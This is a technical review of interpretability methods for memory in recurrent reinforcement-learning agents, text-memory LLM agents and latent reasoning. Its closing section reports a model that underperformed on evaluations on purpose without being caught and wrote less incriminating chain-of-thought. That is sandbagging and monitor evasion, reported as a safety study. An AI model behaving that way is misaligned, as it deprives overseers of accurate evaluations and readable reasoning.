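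The experimenter trained a linear probe to predict one agent's corridor from the other agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than guessing. By step four it was right 75.5 percent of the time, and by step five its macro F1 was 0.903. The experimenter then added the probe's weights for a corridor to the agent's memory during an episode. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly, but it didn't change its route. Only the weights for the right-hand corridor changed the probabilities more than a random vector did, and their effect was 1.35 times as large.

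The post suggests that the policy reads a different direction from the one that best predicts the partner's goal. The two-number example shows how this can happen, since an edit along p never changes 4h₁ − 3h₂.

The experiment leaves other explanations open. Each agent knows its own goal, so a new belief about its partner might change when it enters a corridor but not which corridor it enters. It can also see its partner move, which could correct a false belief within a step or two. Because the partner is visible, the probe's high score may partly reflect the partner's current position, and the post gives no score for a probe on the observation alone. Finally, the two agents shared one set of weights, and according to the post, what looks like knowledge of the partner's intent could be a by-product of this.

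### Why an edit can fail

Probe directions often steer poorly in other networks too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a language model answer more questions correctly, including using a probe's weights and training vectors for the purpose. None consistently improved accuracy on new questions, though the tests were small. A probe can use anything that correlates with the quantity it is trained to predict, so its weights may point towards a side effect of that quantity instead of the quantity itself.

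An edit can also fail because the agent has stored the same information more than once. Suppose a T-maze agent stores the sign in three numbers, each 1 for Up and −1 for Down, and turns up if their sum is positive. A probe that relies on the first number is always right. Flipping that number changes the sum from 3 to 1, so the agent still turns up. The experimenter might conclude that the number has no effect, but flipping either of the others as well would reverse the turn. If the memory update compared the copies, it could also restore the flipped number.

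New observations can also repair an edited memory. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board at every step and can work out its plan again. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to direct a box for four steps, and the agent followed. When they stopped, it switched to a shorter route. An experimenter who edited the memory once and looked only at the end of the episode could have missed the effect. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating their edits at every step. In the T-maze, no later observation shows the sign, so only other content in the agent's memory could restore that information.

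An agent's memory can also return to its usual pattern after being disturbed while the agent repeats a familiar task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games and let them keep their memory across repeated attempts at the same level. Once an agent had adapted to the level, its memory vector went through nearly the same loop of values in every attempt. When the researchers disturbed the memory, it left the loop briefly and then returned.

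To measure this, they ran pairs of episodes that began almost identically. They recorded the distance δ between the two runs, counting differences in both the memory and the environment, and averaged the logarithm of δₜ₊₁ ÷ δₜ over many steps. A negative average means the runs get closer. With an average of −0.05, for example, the distance would shrink to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 steps. The averages were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for untrained ones. A small edit to a trained agent's memory may therefore fade before the agent reaches the choice the experimenter wants to observe.

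Making the edit larger creates a different problem, because it can push the gated outputs of a standard LSTM outside their normal range of −1 to 1. The rest of the network never received such values in training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. A large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence unless it is the change expected from the edited content. Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values of α could make their agent act at random. The post on partner intent reports a similar difficulty in the cooking game Overcooked. Adding a probe's direction for "dish" to the agent's memory lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the experimenter couldn't tell what information the agent was now acting on.

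One precaution is to take the new value from a real episode. Let g be a memory vector recorded at the same point in an episode with the other sign. The experimenter can then give h the probe score that g has:

h′ = h + p × (g·p − h·p) ÷ ‖p‖²

The agent does produce this score in ordinary episodes, but the score may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the vector. In the agent with three copies, flipping one number gives −1, 1, 1, which never occurs in an ordinary episode. Replacing the whole vector with g avoids this. In the T-maze, it also isolates the effect of the sign if the two episodes are otherwise identical. Two Sokoban episodes usually differ in many other ways, so replacing the whole vector would change much more than one part of the plan.

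A stricter test checks whether the agent uses the edited value in its later computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes such a test for language models that track a changing state. Part of the state can be read directly from the list of moves, while a hidden bit depends on their order. The experimenter changes only the hidden bit and checks whether the model's later updates follow from the new value.

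The T-maze with unreliable signs allows the same test. The experimenter edits the remembered lead from one Up sign to three before two Down signs appear. An agent that uses the edited number as its running sum should then turn up instead of down.

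## Finding the memory mechanism in the weights

Editing the memory just before the junction can show that a T-maze agent's turn depends on a stored number, but not how the sign set that number or what kept it unchanged along the corridor. The weights, which stay the same in every episode, determine both. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a step from asking whether a component causes a behaviour to asking what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour.

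Suppose a single LSTM cell stores the sign. One set of weights writes a positive value when the agent sees Up and a negative value when it sees Down. Another set opens the output gate when the agent sees the junction, so the stored value can affect the turn. In between, the forget gate keeps the value. If this gate's inputs add up to 6 in the corridor, its value is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975, so 88 percent of the stored value remains after 50 steps, but only 29 percent after 500. A researcher can work this out from the weights without running the agent in such a long corridor, whereas a probe describes only the kinds of episodes someone recorded.

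Real networks are harder to read because each cell's gates receive input from all the other cells. In an LSTM with 256 cells, these connections alone account for about 262,000 weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a more convenient case, the Sokoban-playing DRC that their group had earlier studied with probes.

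### Future moves in single channels

The DRC's memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The earlier probes combined many channels to predict a future move, but the researchers examined the channels one by one and found that single channels held this information. A box-right channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

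| Channels | Number | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions together |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Most directions have several channels, partly because the agent stores near and distant moves separately. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

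This lets the agent plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box has to go right from a square and another has to go down from it later, a long-term channel holds the later push while the short-term channel for "right" keeps an input gate of the short-term channel for "down" nearly closed. Once the agent has made the first push, the gate opens and the second push moves into the short-term channel for "down".

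To test whether the agent relies on these channels to carry its plan from step to step, the researchers erased the channels' older content. They set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation, so the channel kept recent information but lost anything older. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

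The researchers also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. They counted an edit as a success if it could produce at least one of the alternative moves, a criterion similar to the lenient best-case measure from the probe study.

| Edited content | Using single channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for agent movement support this, but the advantage for box movement is small. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99 percent of the time. These channels feed almost directly into the choice of action, so this result confirms their labels but reveals little about planning.

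### How a path grows

In a convolutional network, the connection from one channel to another is a kernel, a small table of weights that the network applies identically at every square. The DRC's 3-by-3 recurrent kernels determine how a channel's value on one square affects the gates of another channel on that square and its neighbours.

The network starts building paths at the boxes and targets. The layers that process the image are linear, so multiplying their weights with the next kernels gives a single 9-by-9 kernel from the image to each gate. Many of these combined kernels activate path channels next to a box, where its route begins, or next to a target, where a route ends.

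Other kernels then extend the path. A forward kernel in a box-right channel spreads activation one square to the right, because a box pushed right from square 3 lands on square 4. A backward kernel spreads it one square to the left, because a box on square 6 could have been pushed from square 5.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of an open row and its target is on square 8. The complete path has arrows on squares 1 to 7. It starts with arrows on squares 1 and 7, and each application of the kernels extends both ends by one square toward the middle. The two parts meet on square 4 after three applications, while a path growing only from the box would need six applications. The DRC updates its memory several times before each move, so the whole path can appear before the agent has moved far.

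Turn kernels create corners by passing activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. The image and the object channels contribute negative values that keep the path from running through a wall or past a target.

These kernels encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, so the researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model. Most of the evidence for their shape comes from averages over many kernels. Many individual kernels show the expected pattern, but most are shifted or include extra squares, so the averages may make the mechanism look simpler than it is.

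### Dead ends and competing paths

The extension kernels can also remove a path. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a fork. It continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The second wall produced a negative value, which the kernels spread back along the path, weakening it as far as the fork. The other branch then replaced the weakened one and led to a solution. When the researchers forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the planned path went through the wall instead.

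They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which a path had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. However, the edit both removes a negative signal and adds a positive one, which the extension kernels would spread along the path. Setting the value to zero instead would show more clearly how much of the drop the negative signal caused. These percentages also measure the effect on the path's activation, not on the agent's moves.

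If two routes remain open, the short-term channels compete. Their kernels strengthen each channel's own activation and weaken the other directions on the same square. In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes first appeared in memory, but within two steps the route that began with "down" had suppressed the other. With the kernels between the two channels set to zero, both routes stayed active. This edit changes the weights, so it tests the proposed mechanism directly, though only in one level. The "down" route won because the weights make the "down" channel reinforce itself slightly more than the "right" channel does.

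Route length does not decide which route wins the competition. In another level, one route was 13 squares long and the other 7. The researchers wrote most of both routes into the agent's starting memory, leaving two squares of each to fill in. The agent chose the longer route. When they left three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, it chose the shorter one. In normal play, a short route usually connects first, so the agent appears to prefer short routes even though its memory does not represent route length.

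### Reading out and maintaining the plan

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. Kernels therefore copy activation from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel, one square higher. The agent channels also form their own paths from the agent to the box. Next-action channels then pick out the direction stored at the agent's current square, spread it across the board, and pass it to the network's final layers. After the move, the new observation sends a signal of the opposite sign to the path channels, which erases the stored direction the agent just followed.

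Unlike a textbook LSTM, the DRC doesn't rely much on its forget gate to preserve information. Replacing the cell contents with their average values at the start of every step lowered the agent's success rate by 21 percent, while doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by less than 3 percent. When the researchers replaced the gated outputs, the agent solved no levels. The plan therefore persists mainly because the kernels keep rebuilding it from the previous outputs, so a researcher who looked for long-lived content only in the cells would have missed most of the mechanism.

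This account also explains a failure on large boards. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, and its path activations fade as they spread over longer distances. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 so that the activations would travel further. With a small substitute for the final layers, which only fit the original board, the agent could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end. (The paper's main text credits this to a factor of 1.4, but its appendix credits 1.2 and shows 1.4 making the plan chaotic.)

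The improvement is good evidence that fading paths caused these failures. It is less specific evidence for the extension kernels, because the researchers strengthened all the kernels that update the memory, including those for turning and competition.

They also looked for the mechanism in four other agents of the same design, trained separately. All four had long-term and short-term path channels and similar average extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. The automatic method for labelling channels was imperfect. On the original agent, its box and agent labels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7 percent.

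### Whether the agent searches

Before the weight study, researchers disagreed about whether the DRC searches for its plans. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. In the plans they decoded, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. They thought this strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search, but based the comparison on examples.

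In their 2024 probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for these values in the agent's memory. A probe on a whole layer predicted the agent's overall value estimate almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.977, but a probe on averages over the board did nearly as well. The researchers suspect that both probes relied on an indirect count of the squares the agent still had to cross, which nearly determines the value. Probes on single squares had an R² between 0.41 and 0.79, and the researchers found no pattern in them that matched the values of competing plans.

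They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level was only weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly, but acknowledged that it might search using a different rule from A*'s for deciding what to examine next.

Unlike the probe study, the weight study found that the memory can hold two competing routes at the same time and that identifiable kernels choose between them. This rules out the idea that the agent only ever refines a single plan. Whether the agent searches under the stricter definition still depends on whether the strength of a route's activation counts as the route's value.

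Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations are similar to a value function, because targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the agent takes the route with the stronger activation. They also point out that, unlike a value function, the activations do not reflect the penalty for each move. The researchers could make the agent choose a route nearly twice as long as necessary.

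A search algorithm can work without estimating the value of each route. Breadth-first search, for example, explores outwards from a starting point one step at a time and can stop at the first route that reaches the goal, which in an open grid is also a shortest route. The DRC connects a box to a target in a similar enough way that it is reasonable to call the process a search, even if the DRC's memory contains no separate estimate of each route's value.

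The researchers also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for route-finding is strong, but this broader claim again depends on treating the activations as a value function.

The account also explains the agent's routes better than its order of pushes. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from deciding which box to move first, since one box can block another. The researchers can't yet explain when the agent switches between boxes or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. The agent may compare different orders of pushes, or it may rely on learned rules that usually work.

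### Small circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses imagined episodes from this model to train its policy. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives its recurrent update as

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here h is the memory vector, a is the action, and z is a compact code that the network samples using its memory and the current observation. The network also uses the memory and the code together to predict rewards and reconstruct observations, so the agent may remember things that its policy doesn't need.

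*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) reports that the agent relies on sparse memory representations and on small subnetworks, called circuits, that store information and act on it. Some circuits kept the agent's full task performance with as little as 0.16 percent of its original weights.

Sobotka found the circuits with a differentiable extraction method, which uses gradients to select which parts of the network to keep. One common approach gives every weight a switch that can take values between off and on during the search, so that gradients can adjust it. A penalty pushes as many switches as possible toward off. The result is a binary mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes a related method, circuit probing, which looks for the smallest subnetwork that can compute a chosen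 quantity.

Such a search shows that a small circuit is enough for a task, but not that the full agent used only that circuit. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training and can create a network that behaves differently from the original. For example, in Sobotka's results, the circuits appeared early in training, and agents that had not finished training performed better when the circuits were applied as masks.

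Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90 percent. This suggests that the circuits contain weights that matter for behaviour. Showing that they are the right place to edit would require evidence that the same procedure works less well on other sets of weights of the same size. The difficulty of the tasks also matters, because a task that needs only one bit of memory may need only a small circuit, but the abstract does not name the tasks. The study was a spotlight at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

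Sobotka's circuits narrow down where the memory mechanism is in the weights, while the DRC study explains what particular weights do to the memory from one step to the next.

### Memory with the layout of the board

The DRC's design makes this kind of explanation much easier. Its memory has the same layout as the board, apart from shifts of up to two squares. After correcting these shifts, the researchers could lay a channel over a picture of the level and see a path. The memory of an ordinary LSTM or GRU has no such layout, so a researcher has to work out what its numbers mean before interpreting the weights between them.

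Convolution also reduces the number of weights to examine. The kernels that connect one DRC layer's previous outputs to its four gates contain 36,864 weights (4 × 32 × 32 × 9). If every stored value on the 10-by-10 board had its own connection to every gate, there would be about 41 million. A rule that a researcher finds in one kernel applies across the whole board, except near the edges.

Taufeeque and colleagues warn that an ordinary LSTM, a Transformer or an agent for another game might learn a different algorithm. The DRC's kernels explain how an agent builds a plan over several steps, but because Sokoban is fully visible, they don't explain how an agent in the T-maze would remember a sign it can no longer see.

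Researchers can avoid analysing an ordinary agent's unfamiliar memory directly by studying a model trained to imitate the agent. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a Gridworld Agent* trains a Transformer to imitate the behaviour of a convolutional LSTM agent on a simple memory task. Researchers have more tools for analysing Transformers, but the results describe the Transformer, which may store different information from the original agent.

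## Memory designed to be read

Few recurrent agents have a memory laid out in a way that is as easy to interpret as the DRC's. Some researchers therefore build agents whose memory has an intended meaning, either by dividing it into named parts or by having the agent keep it in words. A label or a sentence is easier to read than 256 unnamed numbers, but the agent may still act on something other than what the label or sentence describes.

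### An estimate and an uncertainty

Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes an agent that draws two things from its memory: an estimate, μ, and an uncertainty, Σ. RWKV is a recurrent design with a memory of fixed size that can process whole sequences in parallel during training. In the simplest version of the proposal, the memory consists of two running totals:

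pₜ = A₁pₜ₋₁ + B₁xₜ

qₜ = A₂qₜ₋₁ + B₂φ(xₜ)

Here x is the input and φ is some function of it. If φ squares the input, for example, the agent can compute the average and spread of its observations from the totals. The estimate comes from p, and the uncertainty comes from p and q together. The layers that choose actions and predict future reward receive only μ and Σ.

In the full design, a learned readout computes μ and Σ from the memory of an RWKV network. The policy receives only μ and Σ at the current step, but the rest of the memory can still affect their later values, so they don't include everything the agent remembers.

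Xiao tested the idea in a small pilot without a full RWKV network. A hidden label is either −1 or +1, and each observation is the label plus random noise. The noise level is also hidden and changes from episode to episode. At each step, the agent can guess the label or wait for another observation. A correct guess adds 1 to the reward, a wrong guess subtracts 1, and each wait subtracts 0.05. The pilot compared three agents, each trained three times.

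| Agent | Average return | Return in the hardest episodes | Return with more noise than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.018 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| One summary of the evidence | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

Xiao concludes that representing uncertainty explicitly helps most when the noise is high. But the differences are smaller than the error ranges, so the pilot shows only that the readable agent did about as well as the other recurrent one. The task also needs little memory. An agent without memory can wait for an observation far from zero and then guess, which is probably why the one tested came so close to the others.

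### Whether the numbers match their names

In the full design, μ and Σ are learned from reward, and the training objective doesn't refer to uncertainty. Suppose a trained agent's Σ does rise when the evidence is poor. The readout could output 1/Σ instead, and the agent would behave the same way as long as the later layers inverted it again. Training wouldn't favour either version, but in the second, the number called "uncertainty" would rise as the agent became more certain. Quantising a memory vector similarly makes its values easy to list without giving them a meaning.

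The pilot avoids this problem by using what Xiao calls running mean and running uncertainty statistics in place of a learned readout. But an uncertainty can be about different things. If the noise has a known standard deviation σ, and n observations have an average of x̄, the log-odds that the label is +1 are

2nx̄ ÷ σ²

If σ = 1 and the observations average 0.5, the log-odds equal n. The probability of +1 is then 0.88 after two observations and 0.98 after four, even if the spread is the same in both cases. A measure of spread alone would describe how noisy the observations are, but not how sure the agent should be about the label.

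Xiao also tried training μ and Σ to match the mean and variance of the true belief about the label, which the simulator can compute. Like the added objective of Leeftink and colleagues, this ties part of the agent's memory to a chosen quantity. With the extra training, average return was 0.921 on familiar noise levels and 0.634 on higher ones. Without it, the returns were 0.919 and 0.650. The choice of targets may have limited the benefit, because the variance of a label that is −1 or +1 is always 1 minus the square of the mean, so the variance target adds no information.

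The pilot checked the agents' confidence by comparing the probabilities implied by their guesses with how often they were right. At the higher noise levels, the average error was 0.160 for the agent with an explicit uncertainty and 0.164 for the one with a single summary. This comparison measures the policy's output rather than Σ. Xiao doesn't report a direct test, which would raise Σ while keeping μ fixed and check whether the agent waits longer.

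The theory in the paper doesn't settle the matter either. One proposition assumes that the belief can be recovered from the memory with an error of at most ε, and limits the resulting loss of reward to 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which each later reward is discounted. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 1 percent gives a limit of 200, which is already the largest possible difference in total discounted reward between two policies. The memory would have to be considerably more accurate for the limit to be useful.

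### What enters the update

A designer also influences the contents of memory by choosing the inputs to its update. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compared five ways of including the agent's last action. In the simplest networks, with x standing for the old memory vector and the new observation joined together, the two main designs are

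additive: hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + vₐ)

multiplicative: hₜ = tanh(Wₐxₜ)

The additive network uses the same weights W after every action and adds a vector vₐ that depends on the action. The multiplicative network has separate weights for each action. A "deep additive" network first passes the action through a separate small network, and a "factored" network approximates the multiplicative one with fewer weights. The fifth design does not use the action.

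Ring World shows why it matters whether the memory update includes the action. The agent moves at random around a circle of ten positions, one of which looks different from the rest. It has to predict how soon it would reach that marked position by walking steadily in either direction. Two steps clockwise from the mark and two steps anticlockwise produce the same observations but end in different places. If the update doesn't include the action, the memory vector is the same in both cases, and no probe can recover which way the agent went.

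The additive network receives the information but can't easily use it. Suppose the memory marks the agent's position by setting one of ten numbers high. A clockwise move has to shift the high value one place in one direction, and an anticlockwise move one place in the other. A network with a table of weights for each action can learn the two shifts separately, but the additive network has to produce both with the same W.

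The multiplicative networks made the best predictions. The simple version learned the task even when training traced errors back only six steps, less than the length of the ring. Schlegel and colleagues also mapped the memory vectors in two dimensions, placing similar vectors close together. In the multiplicative network, the vectors mostly formed one cluster for each position. In the best additive network, they also separated by the last action, even after longer training, and in a typical one they didn't separate by position at all. The maps cover only a few training runs, but they suggest that the form of the update affects how easy a memory is to read, as well as what it can hold.

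The action hardly matters in the T-maze, because the sign means the same thing however the agent moves afterwards. All the designs performed similarly, and a GRU that didn't receive the action did best. In a version where the agent has to turn to face the walls, the multiplicative networks did best, while the additive networks and those without the action failed to learn within 300,000 steps. The multiplicative GRU also learned faster than the additive one in a partially observed lunar landing task, even though its memory held 64 numbers and the additive GRU's held 152. Its memory had to be smaller because the researchers gave the networks similar numbers of weights.

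The drawback of a multiplicative update is that it needs many more weights than an additive one. For an Atari agent with 18 actions, 1,024 inputs and 1,024 memory numbers, the researchers estimate about 2 million weights for an additive update and 38 million for a multiplicative one.

They also list obstacles to analysing recurrent agents:

- The memory vectors have to come from whole episodes that the agent could really experience. Random behaviour may leave many situations out.
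- Most tools for examining memory come from language processing and don't connect the memory to the environment and the agent's behaviour.
- Many tools need a correct answer for each step. Even in a simulator, it can be very hard to determine the right action.
- A score doesn't show when the agent makes a long-term decision, whether it keeps to it, or when its policy will fail.

The paper's references end in 2022, and the Sokoban studies have since addressed the second and third obstacles in one game. They used the agent's own later moves as the correct answers for their probes, so they didn't need to know the best move.

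### Memory kept as text

Agents built on language models can keep their memory in words. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from memory in a model's weights or in its internal vectors. In its formal description, the agent stores material from its experience, reorganises it, and retrieves part of it when it has to act. The action depends on the current observation, the retrieved memory and the task.

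The simplest text memory is a log of everything the agent has seen and done. Anyone can read it, but it contains the history rather than the agent's conclusions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes that the language model in such an agent has to work out the agent's belief internally at each step. In the T-maze with unreliable signs, the log might read "up, up, down" without showing how likely the agent thinks it is that the treasure is up.

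Other designs keep a written summary of what the agent believes about the world state. According to *Agent-BRACE* (2026), several earlier agents do this but record only their best guess, so a claim with a probability of 0.80 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.94. Agent-BRACE attaches an expression of uncertainty to each claim, and trains the part that writes the belief together with the part that acts on it.

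*Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses a separate program, rather than the language model, to update the belief with Bayes' rule. The language model receives this belief as its only context when it acts. The probabilities are therefore accurate, provided that the program has a correct model of the environment. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a belief specified by hand, to test whether showing it to the agent improves its decisions. In both designs, even a correct belief does not show how the language model turns it into an action.

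### Testing a written memory

MemHarness (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is an agent with a written memory, which its designers tested by changing its inputs. It stores short pieces of advice from earlier episodes, such as to look on countertops after finding several cabinets empty, and a description of the situation each piece came from. When the agent requests advice, the system retrieves the three most relevant pieces. The agent's own language model, which has 7 billion weights, compares the situations they came from with the present one, then rewrites the advice or rejects it. It acts on the rewritten advice, or on its own reasoning if it rejected everything. Reinforcement learning trained all these steps together, mainly on whether the agent completed its task.

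The researchers tested the agent on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and on shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then removed the sources or replaced each one with the source of a random memory.

| Source supplied | ALFWorld: advice rejected | ALFWorld: success | WebShop: advice rejected | WebShop: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.7% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 75.6% |
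| None | 7.8% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 73.0% |
| Random | 13.3% | 84.3% | 63.3% | 73.6% |

The agent rejected more advice when the source was wrong, so the source's contents affect its decisions. Wu and colleagues conclude that it compares the past situation with the present one. The success rates fit this explanation less well. If the agent relied heavily on a correct source, a false source should lower its success rate more than a missing one, but the drop was smaller. This may be because the agent always received a source in training, so a missing one is an unfamiliar input. The agent may also lose little by rejecting advice.

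The second explanation has some support. With its stored memory switched off, the agent still succeeded in 83.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.6 percent of WebShop tasks, although it could still see its last few observations and actions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without the memory system succeeded in 76.4 and 66.1 percent. Much of the memory system's benefit had therefore passed into the weights during training, where nobody can read it. Someone who read only the retrieved advice would see a small part of why the agent succeeded.

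Advice that reads well can also be unhelpful. When an untrained copy of the language model did the rewriting, success in ALFWorld fell to 77.7 percent, below the score without stored memory. Comparisons in this game are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports identical scores for the agent without memory in familiar and unfamiliar rooms across all six task categories, which is unlikely unless one set was copied from the other.

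In a further experiment, the researchers took 1,000 cases from each game in which a retrieved memory applied, and had another language model change a single fact in the observation so that the memory no longer did. In one case, it changed an empty drawer to one with a mug in it, so advice about where else to look for a mug was no longer needed.

| Game | Observation | Advice left unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
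|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld | Edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| WebShop | Original | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop | Edited | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The output shifted in the right direction, but not by much. In ALFWorld, the agent left more than a third of the advice unchanged after the edit had made it inapplicable or misleading. In WebShop, the agent had already rejected most of the advice while it still applied. The experiment also lacked a control in which an edit of the same size left the advice valid, so some of the shift may be a reaction to any change in the text.

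This experiment scored only the rewritten advice, not the actions that followed, and it changed the observation while keeping the memory the same. A stronger test would change the advice itself, for example from "look on the countertops" to "look in the drawers", and record where the agent goes. Such edits are much easier to make in text than in a memory vector, because the experimenter doesn't need a probe to find the right direction and the edited memory is still an ordinary sentence.

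### Written and latent reasoning

Language models also use text as a working memory within a single task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and reads them back as it continues. In latent reasoning, the model feeds an internal vector back in as its next input without turning it into a word. The vector plays much the same role as a recurrent agent's memory vector and is hard to read for the same reasons. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) points out that there is no readable correct answer to train a vector on, whereas people can write example reasoning steps for a model that reasons in text.

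In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined small language models that reason with six such vectors. They first stopped the reasoning early to check whether the models needed it. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any latent reasoning, so explaining the vectors would have revealed almost nothing about the answers.

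On arithmetic problems, the models did need the vectors, so the researchers looked up the ten vocabulary items closest to each one. In a problem about 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, they found 30, 40 and 70, the results of the expected steps. Treating numbers given in the question as already available, they found a complete expected solution in 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, but in only 24 to 36 percent of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared in at most 8 percent.

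Dilgren and Wiegreffe then changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. In the most readable model, every step passed all three checks in 67 percent of correct answers. This confirms that the vectors track the calculation, but the researchers don't claim that the model uses the decoded steps to reach its answer. They also warn that the models learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words. Models that learn latent reasoning in other ways could be harder to read.

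*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a decoder that turns its vectors into written steps. On about half the questions, the decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in order. The researchers also tested the model on pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value. The decoded steps usually contained the new value, and the answer followed the decoded steps far more often than in earlier latent models. This is closer to the test a readable memory needs, although it changes the question rather than the vector.

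Written reasoning can also become less informative while remaining in plain words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought reveals less about what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests of this kind and that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions.

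*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra also uses a looped design, which passes vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. OpenAI's researchers told critics that they had limited the loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to such changes. The safety overview doesn't attribute the decrease to the loops, and a model that writes out its reasoning can omit parts of it with or without loops.
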